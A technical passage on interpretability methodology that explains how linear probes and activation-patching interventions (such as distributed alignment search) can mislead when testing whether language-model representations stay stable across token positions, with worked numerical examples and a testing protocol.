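Accuracy is especially misleading when one label is rare. Tang and colleagues' data has 100 possible objects, and in their example passage eight of them are in boxes at the end. A set of probes that always outputs "absent" is right about the other 92, so its accuracy is 92%. A set that finds four of the eight objects and wrongly marks six absent ones as present is right about 4 + 86 = 90 objects, so its accuracy is lower, although it has clearly learned something.

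| | Always "absent" | Finds four of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 90% |
| Recall (share of present objects found) | 0% | 50% |
| Precision (share of reported objects that are present) | undefined | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy (average over the two classes) | 50% | 72% |

Tang and colleagues scored only objects that the passage had mentioned, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. In CodeLlama-13B, their probes for a box's contents at each change reached 88% accuracy but found only 29% of the objects.

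When a probe is tested at several positions in a text, the mix of labels can change from one position to the next. If a story has introduced two of 100 possible objects by its second sentence and eight by its tenth, the score for always answering "absent" falls from 98% to 92%. This decline in accuracy has nothing to do with the model. Researchers can avoid the problem by using the same mix of labels at every position, or by reporting recall and precision at each position.

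### Errors in tests over time

Position is correlated with many other things in a text, and a probe may detect any of them. In a list of statements like "the apple is in Box E", each statement has about seven tokens, so the fifth box comes near token 35. A probe for "fifth in the list" could succeed by detecting the token position. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) used lists of 20 such statements and shuffled the objects between them, which prevents a probe for objects from relying on position. But a box's place in the list and its token position still increase together. Researchers can separate the two by adding a random amount of padding before and between the statements. The blogger jackransome did this in preliminary experiments on Qwen3-14B, described in *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*.

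Another way to separate a property from position is to vary the grammar. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tests whether models represent which entity has which role in a sentence, such as the doer or the one acted on. The doer usually comes first in English, so the paper puts each role in both positions, for example by using active and passive sentences. Position alone then does not indicate the role.

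Some probes transfer between positions for a trivial reason. The residual stream starts as the token's embedding, which in most current models is the same wherever the token appears. A probe that recognizes "Tuesday" at the word "Tuesday" will therefore work anywhere in a text, even in an untrained model. To test whether the model keeps track of the day, researchers should probe a token that doesn't itself indicate the day, such as the full stop of a later sentence.

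A careless split between training and test data can also inflate a probe's score. Activations at neighbouring tokens have a lot in common, including features specific to their document. If a researcher puts a random 10% of all tokens in the test set, about 99% of the test tokens in the middle of a document will have at least one direct neighbour in the training set. Suppose the apple stays in Box 2 throughout a story about a lighthouse. The probe can learn to associate activations about lighthouses with Box 2 and score well on test tokens from the same story. Each document should go entirely into one set, and it's better still to hold out some entities and sentence patterns as well. *Shifting Mechanisms* trained its probes on 1,000 prompts, tested them on 1,000 others, and repeated the process eight times with new prompts.

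Researchers also have to choose between one probe for all positions and a separate probe for each. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) fits a separate linear probe for every layer and position in small transformers. Separate probes can show whether a feature is decodable somewhere, but they can't show that two positions share a code. A single linear probe for all positions can also succeed without a shared code, as in the example of ten separate readouts for the triangle of beliefs. A nonlinear probe can do so even more easily, because it can detect the position and apply a different rule at each one. Researchers can address this problem by leaving some positions out of training and testing the probe on those.

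Later tokens can also draw on more of the text. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) probed SmolLM2-360M at four successive positions on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence. In a middle layer, accuracy was 31 to 33 points higher at the last of the four than at the first. This is another reason to compare a transferred probe with one trained at the position being tested.

Length causes similar problems. Google's probes for detecting attacks were trained on short prompts, and on very long ones they missed attacks or raised false alarms. Besides having different positions, a long text differs from a short one in its topics, number of entities and number of chances for a false alarm. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that how models retrieve information depended more on the number of entities than on the length of the text. A cleaner comparison puts the same statement early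 in one text and late in another, uses filler that introduces no new entities, and keeps the total length constant.

Finally, some studies compare activations directly by cosine similarity, which a few very large entries can dominate. Suppose two activations each have 4,096 entries, one of which equals 100 in both, while the rest are unrelated random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. Their cosine similarity is about

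100² / (100² + 4,095) = 0.71

High similarity between activations can look like a stable representation even when it comes from a single large entry they share. Subtracting the average activation and dividing each entry by its standard deviation removes this effect. A researcher should also report the similarity between activations from unrelated texts as a baseline.

### Why probes fail

When a probe fails, the activations may not contain the property in a usable form, or the researcher may have probed the wrong place. Moving a probe by a few tokens can make a large difference. In the unfinished line "Box 1 contains the", Tang and colleagues' probes for the contents of the box had a precision of 9% at "1" and 57% at "the", two tokens later. The last token is not always the best place to probe. In *Represented but misread*, further training left the information in the tokens of the text almost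 unchanged, but in four of six model families that information became harder to decode at the final position for at least one collection of texts. A researcher who probed only the final position might have concluded that the models had lost the information.

The best layer to probe can also change within a text, which may partly explain why the Othello probes became less accurate late in the game.

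A probe may also fail because researchers chose the wrong variable. Othello-GPT's board was hard to read when squares were labelled black or white, but easy when they were labelled "mine" or "the opponent's". Similarly, when Gurnee and colleagues studied line breaks, one of the quantities they first tried to probe combined the current position and the line width, which the model represents separately.

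If the model encodes a variable nonlinearly, a linear probe can fail even with the right variable, token and layer. A more flexible probe might succeed, but it may compute the answer itself. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) studied small transformers trained on arithmetic, and discounted some of its probes' successes in an earlier layer because the signal was gone in a later one. It also tried probes that assume digits lie on a circle, which found nothing in one type of model even though those models did the arithmetic well. A probe built for one shape can therefore miss a property that the model encodes in another.

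A code that depends on a second variable is the hardest case to recognize. Suppose a model represents a person's place in a list as a fraction of the list's length. A probe for "first", "second" or "third" would work perfectly on lists of any one length, but it would confuse the first of two people with the third of six, because both would have the value 0.5.

Jackransome may have found something like this. In Qwen3-14B, three directions at the last token of the prompt affected which person the model answered about. Activations for different positions in the list overlapped in these directions when lists of two to six names were plotted together, but each list length gave a clean curve when plotted separately. Jackransome notes that another representation in the same directions could have distorted the curves. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* reports a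 simpler kind of dependence, in which the binding subspace shifts between contexts in a consistent pattern.

In a cross-time test, either kind of dependence would look like an unstable code. A story usually introduces more people as it goes on, so a curve that changes with the number of people also changes with position. The researcher would have to hold the number of people constant when comparing early and late positions.

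### A protocol for claims of stability

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a model represents the apple's box in the same way from position 50 to position 5,000. A sound test would go roughly as follows:

1. **State the claim first.** Name the property, its possible values, the kind of token, the layers and the range of positions, and say which result would count against the claim.
2. **Build texts that separate the variables.** Vary the apple's box, its place in the list, the token position and the number of entities independently, with random padding. Keep the mix of labels the same at every position, and probe tokens that don't name the box.
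3. **Split by document.** Keep some objects and sentence patterns for the test set only. Choose the layer and the penalty on a third set of documents.
4. **Fill in the whole grid.** Fit a linear probe at each of several positions with the same number of examples, and test it at all of them. Fit another probe to half of the positions and test it on the other half. Report average scores, recall and precision as well as accuracy.
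5. **Repeat the grid with baselines.** Use an untrained model with the same architecture, the starting vectors alone, and labels shuffled among examples at the same position. Add a classifier that gets only simple facts about the text, such as its length and the token's position. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) includes a baseline of this kind, which knows a token's frequency, length and type but not the direction of its vector.
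6. **Use enough shuffles.** With 20 shuffles, as *Learning to Read Out* points out, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A researcher who tests 32 layers and corrects for that number needs at least 639. To estimate the uncertainty, resample whole documents, because the tokens within one are not independent.
7. **Diagnose any failure.** If the old probe fails at a later position, fit a fresh one there. If that works, subtract the average activation at each position and try the old probe again. Then fit a linear map between the two positions on some of the boxes and test it on the others. If the fresh probe fails too, try other tokens, layers and variables before concluding that the model has lost track of the apple.
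8. **Test whether the model uses the code.** Change the activation along the direction found at position 50, do the same at position 5,000, and check whether the model's answer changes to the same new box both times.

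## What interventions add to probing, and how they can mislead

A probe can decode a property that does not affect the model's answer. In the box task, for example, probes decoded the remove tag best at a token where erasing the tag did not change the answer. To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

### Changing one part of an activation

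Copying a whole activation from one run into another changes everything the activation contains. Subspace patching copies only the part along chosen directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula for a single direction v of length 1:

patched h = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Here h is the original activation and h′ is the one from the other run. If v = (1, 0), h = (3, 1) and h′ = (−2, 4), the result is (−2, 1), which takes its value along v from h′ and its value perpendicular to v from h. For several directions, the formula becomes h + P(h′ − h), where the matrix P projects onto the subspace that the directions span.

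Removal by projection sets the part along v to zero:

h − (v·h)v

In the example, this gives (0, 1). Removal tests whether the model needs the information, while patching tests whether changing the information is enough to change the answer. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both removal and its opposite, which keeps only the subspace.

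A good control for patching a subspace is to patch the rest of the activation instead. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) gave Llama-3-8B example translations such as "water → eau", without naming the target language. It then took the final token's activation in layer 30 and replaced its values within a small subspace with those from a prompt for a different language. This switched the output to that language about two thirds of the time, while replacing everything outside the subspace never did.

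### Learning the subspace from the model's output

The directions for these experiments can come from a probe, but researchers can also search for the directions that change the output in the right way. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method for this called distributed alignment search, or DAS. It starts from a hypothesis about a variable, such as "the model finds the answer from the person's place in the list", and then works as follows:

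1. Take two prompts with different values of the variable, and work out what the answer to the first should become if it had the second prompt's value.
2. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R, replace the first k coordinates of the first activation with those of the second, and rotate the result back.
3. Run the remaining layers and compute the loss, −log p(expected answer).
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the loss over many pairs of prompts, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

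In symbols, the new activation is

R⁻¹[(I − D)Rh + DRh′]

where D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. This is the same operation as h + P(h′ − h), with P = R⁻¹DR. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the expected answer.

A small network shows why the rotation matters. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" only if both are 1. Its two neurons compute

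h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. For the inputs (1, 1) the sum is 1.88, and for (0, 1) it is 0.60. Suppose a researcher wants to change only the first input, from 0 to 1, by copying the first neuron from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run. The sum rises only to 1.54, so the answer is still "no". Each neuron mixes both inputs. After a rotation by 20 degrees, each coordinate equals one input, and the same swap gives 1.88 and the answer "yes".

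Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They tested the hypothesis that the network first checks each pair separately. Accuracy was 100% when they matched the hypothesis's variables to a learned subspace, but at most 73% when they matched them to groups of individual neurons. Researchers using DAS still have to choose k, the size of the subspace, but a later version described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

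A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the subspace encodes the hypothesized variable. In a BERT model, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But the subspace split almost perfectly into two smaller ones, one for each word, which showed that the model had stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them.

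### A readable curve with no effect

The blogger jackransome compared probes with a variant of DAS in Qwen3-14B. The results are preliminary and come from one author, one model and one kind of story, but they show how the two methods can disagree. The stories are adapted from Prakash and colleagues' work on lookbacks. In each story, two to six people each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes is in their container.

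Linear probes at the people's names recovered each person's place in the list with 98% accuracy. Along the top three PCA directions of the probes' weights, the activations formed a clean curve. Jackransome then swapped the activations' components along these directions between two people's names, in layers where the question should already have picked up the order of the names but the drinks should not yet have done so. If the model used the curve, it would then answer with the wrong person's drink. The answer didn't change at any layer tested.

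Next, jackransome learned a three-dimensional subspace by gradient descent on the model's answer. For the activations rᵢ and rⱼ at two names, the swap was

new rᵢ = rᵢ − rᵢWᵀW + rⱼWᵀW

and the same with i and j exchanged. W is a matrix with three rows, and training adjusted it to make the other person's drink more likely. On 64 new prompts, the swap changed the answer to that drink 86% of the time.

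The contrast was smaller at the colon that ends the prompt. Probes were also 98% accurate there. Copying their top three directions from another prompt changed the answer as intended 60% of the time, mostly when the new target was the first or second person. Copying a learned subspace instead worked 88% of the time, and more evenly across the list. This is the subspace in which the curve's shape depended on how many people the story named.

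Jackransome concludes that the probes at the names found a real representation of order that the model does not use. Another possible explanation is that the probes' weights differ from the directions along which the model encodes order, a problem that Modell's method addresses. Six probes can also differ along five dimensions, so intervening on only the top three may have left part of the code in place.

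The learned swap may also be inexact. WᵀW is a true projection only if the rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1, and jackransome does not mention enforcing this. If the rows were perpendicular but had length 1.5, the swap would move each activation 2.25 times as far as the real difference between the two names. Part of the 86% could therefore come from exaggerating that difference.

### Dormant pathways

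Even a correctly scaled patch can have the right effect for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes a number x, computes three neurons, and outputs x again:

h = (x, 0, x)
output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first neuron contains x but has no effect on the output, the second could affect the output but is always zero, and the third passes on the signal. Suppose the original input is 1, the second input is 5, and we patch along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two neurons. This changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although the third neuron hasn't changed. The patch used the difference between the inputs in the first neuron to activate the second, which is normally zero.

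They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary", and to do so it uses a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used DAS to look for this signal inside the feed-forward block of layer 8 and in the residual stream after that layer. The feed-forward block has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions cannot affect the output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

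| What the researchers patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later steps can pick up | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot change the output by itself. Patching the whole block had no useful effect. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects.

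In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test would reject even a correct direction. In the toy network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1). The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

The objection depends on the vector having a length of 0.45, whereas the patching formula requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the rescaled vector gives an output of exactly 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test therefore accepts both directions here. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between them artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden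 layer swaps their roles.

The evidence from GPT-2 matters more. Wu and colleagues point out that patching the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the signal, so one of them can matter without reversing the answer alone. The right name is normally about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and a 46.7% reduction in the logit difference would lower this substantially, to between six and seven times. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward block's weights with random matrices, so such an effect can hardly show what the block had learned.

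Both groups found that the direction in the residual stream works, with accuracies of 75% and 70%. Every layer's output at a token passes through the residual stream, so no signal at that token can bypass the patch. Most of the experiments on entities and order patch the residual stream, which makes them less vulnerable to this problem but no less vulnerable to others.

### Maps that fit any network

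DAS applies a rotation, which is a linear map, to activations, but the theory behind the method also allows nonlinear maps. Under a few assumptions they consider reasonable, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers can match any algorithm to any network that solves the same task if they place no limit on the map.

One assumption is that different inputs always give different activations, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for transformers. Another guarantees that some activation will make the network produce the algorithm's answer. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify both prompts from their activations, work out what the algorithm would answer, and select an activation that produces this answer, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

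The proof does not show whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They used Pythia models and sentences like the one about Mary and John, with an algorithm that has a single variable for the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on held-out sentences even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

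Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore makes a high score informative, but it also assumes that models encode things linearly. Researchers may miss a nonlinear code under this restriction, but without it they may find a code in anything. Even linear maps need a baseline with random weights, because Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could partly control a random network once its hidden layer was far larger than its 16-number input.

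The danger is greater in studies of stability, because a nonlinear map, like a nonlinear probe, could apply a different code at each position. The variable would then look stable even if the model's code had changed completely.

### Activations the model never produces

Patching combines parts of two real activations, and the result may be unlike anything the model produces on its own. Suppose the activations for the months lie on a ring of radius 1, with one month at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate of the first month into the second gives (1, 1), which is off the ring because it is 1.41 from the centre. Steering in a straight line between two points on a curve can also produce activations that are off the curve.

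Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that copying single coordinates will eventually produce such points for almost any shape. They also found that three common methods moved activations away from the natural ones: DAS, SAE reconstructions, and adding average differences, as Feng and Steinhardt did to exchange binding labels. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the original conclusions wrong, because the discrepancy may not affect later layers.

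An intervention can have the intended effect through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. In one small constructed network, adding the average difference between classes A and B makes the network classify every B input as an A. For one of the two B inputs, this works only because the change activates a neuron that no natural input activates. The result appears to confirm how the network tells A from B, but it depends partly on that neuron, which plays no role when the network processes natural inputs.

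In an extended version of this network, the same change produces the intended answer in some contexts and an unrelated third answer in others. This could also happen when testing a patch at positions 50 and 5,000, because the context differs as well as the position. If the patch fails at position 5,000, the code may have changed, or the unnatural activation may have interacted with something else in the text.

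To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same values. In a model based on Llama, giving this term a small weight made the patched activations more natural without lowering accuracy. In simulations, subspaces that kept activations closer to natural ones also worked better on new classes. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers test their interventions in several contexts and report how far the interventions move activations.

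### Effects that copies and backups hide

An intervention can also have no effect even when the model uses the information being changed. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which normally inactive components took over when another component stopped working. The model may instead hold several copies of the same information, so changing one makes no difference.

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports experiments with prompts that teach a task through a few worked examples. Probes were 100% accurate, but replacing the activation at a single position with one from a prompt for another task never switched the model to that task, at any of 28 layers. Setting activations at single positions to zero did not lower the model's accuracy either. Replacing the activations at all of the example answers together switched the task up to 96% of the time at layer 8.

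The high figure applies only to tasks with compatible formats. Of 56 pairs of tasks, seven reached 50% and 40 stayed below 10%. Still, a researcher who had tried only single positions would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use the information. Oh and Demberg similarly warn that the small sets of attention heads they found in their experiments on swapped boxes may leave out backup heads.

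### Testing a code across positions

To test stability by intervention, a researcher would learn a linear subspace at one position and check whether intervening on it has the same effect at others. For the apple's location, the researcher could place the same statement after 50 or 5,000 tokens of filler, keeping its distance from the question constant. They would run DAS only on the early version and apply the learned P to the late one without further training. They would need to compare the result with those from a subspace learned at the late position, which shows how well any patch can work there, and from a random subspace of the same size.

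This first step shows only that the model uses the same directions at both positions, and the code could still change within them. For example, the rotating code described earlier turns within the plane of u and v, and by step 18 it has reversed. If the researcher's subspace is that whole plane, swapping it between two prompts at step 18 will still work perfectly, because the swap moves whatever the plane contains.

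To detect the reversal, the researcher has to copy a value from one position to another. Let s be the early position, t the late one, and m the average activation at each position. The patched activation is then

hₜ + P[(hₛ − mₛ) − (hₜ − mₜ)]

Subtracting the averages keeps a shift with position from looking like a new code. If the code is stable, a copied "Box 2" should make the model answer as though the apple were in Box 2, wherever the value was copied from. In the example, however, +u means "yes" at step 0 but "no" at step 18, so the patch would push the answer the wrong way.

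Jackransome's swap has some of these features. It moved the learned part of an activation between names at different positions, with random padding, and the model could usually use the transferred part. Those positions must therefore share at least part of the code. But the training covered all the positions, and the stories were short.

In Gemma 2 2B, the interchangeable subspaces that Tang and colleagues found for the order of early and late objects were also highly similar. But the researchers patched both at the last token of the prompt, so the result compares two kinds of event at one position. Oh and Demberg estimated one direction per binding label by averaging over the tokens for boxes and objects, which assumes part of what a cross-time test would have to show. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) applied DAS at individual steps of a sequence,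 as a cross-time test requires, but in small networks built for number tasks.

The closest experiment over longer stretches of text is by Lampinen and colleagues, who found that steering along one direction had opposite effects before and after a conversation about chakras. They added a fixed vector instead of copying a value. The conversation also changed both the topic and the position, so either could have caused the reversal.
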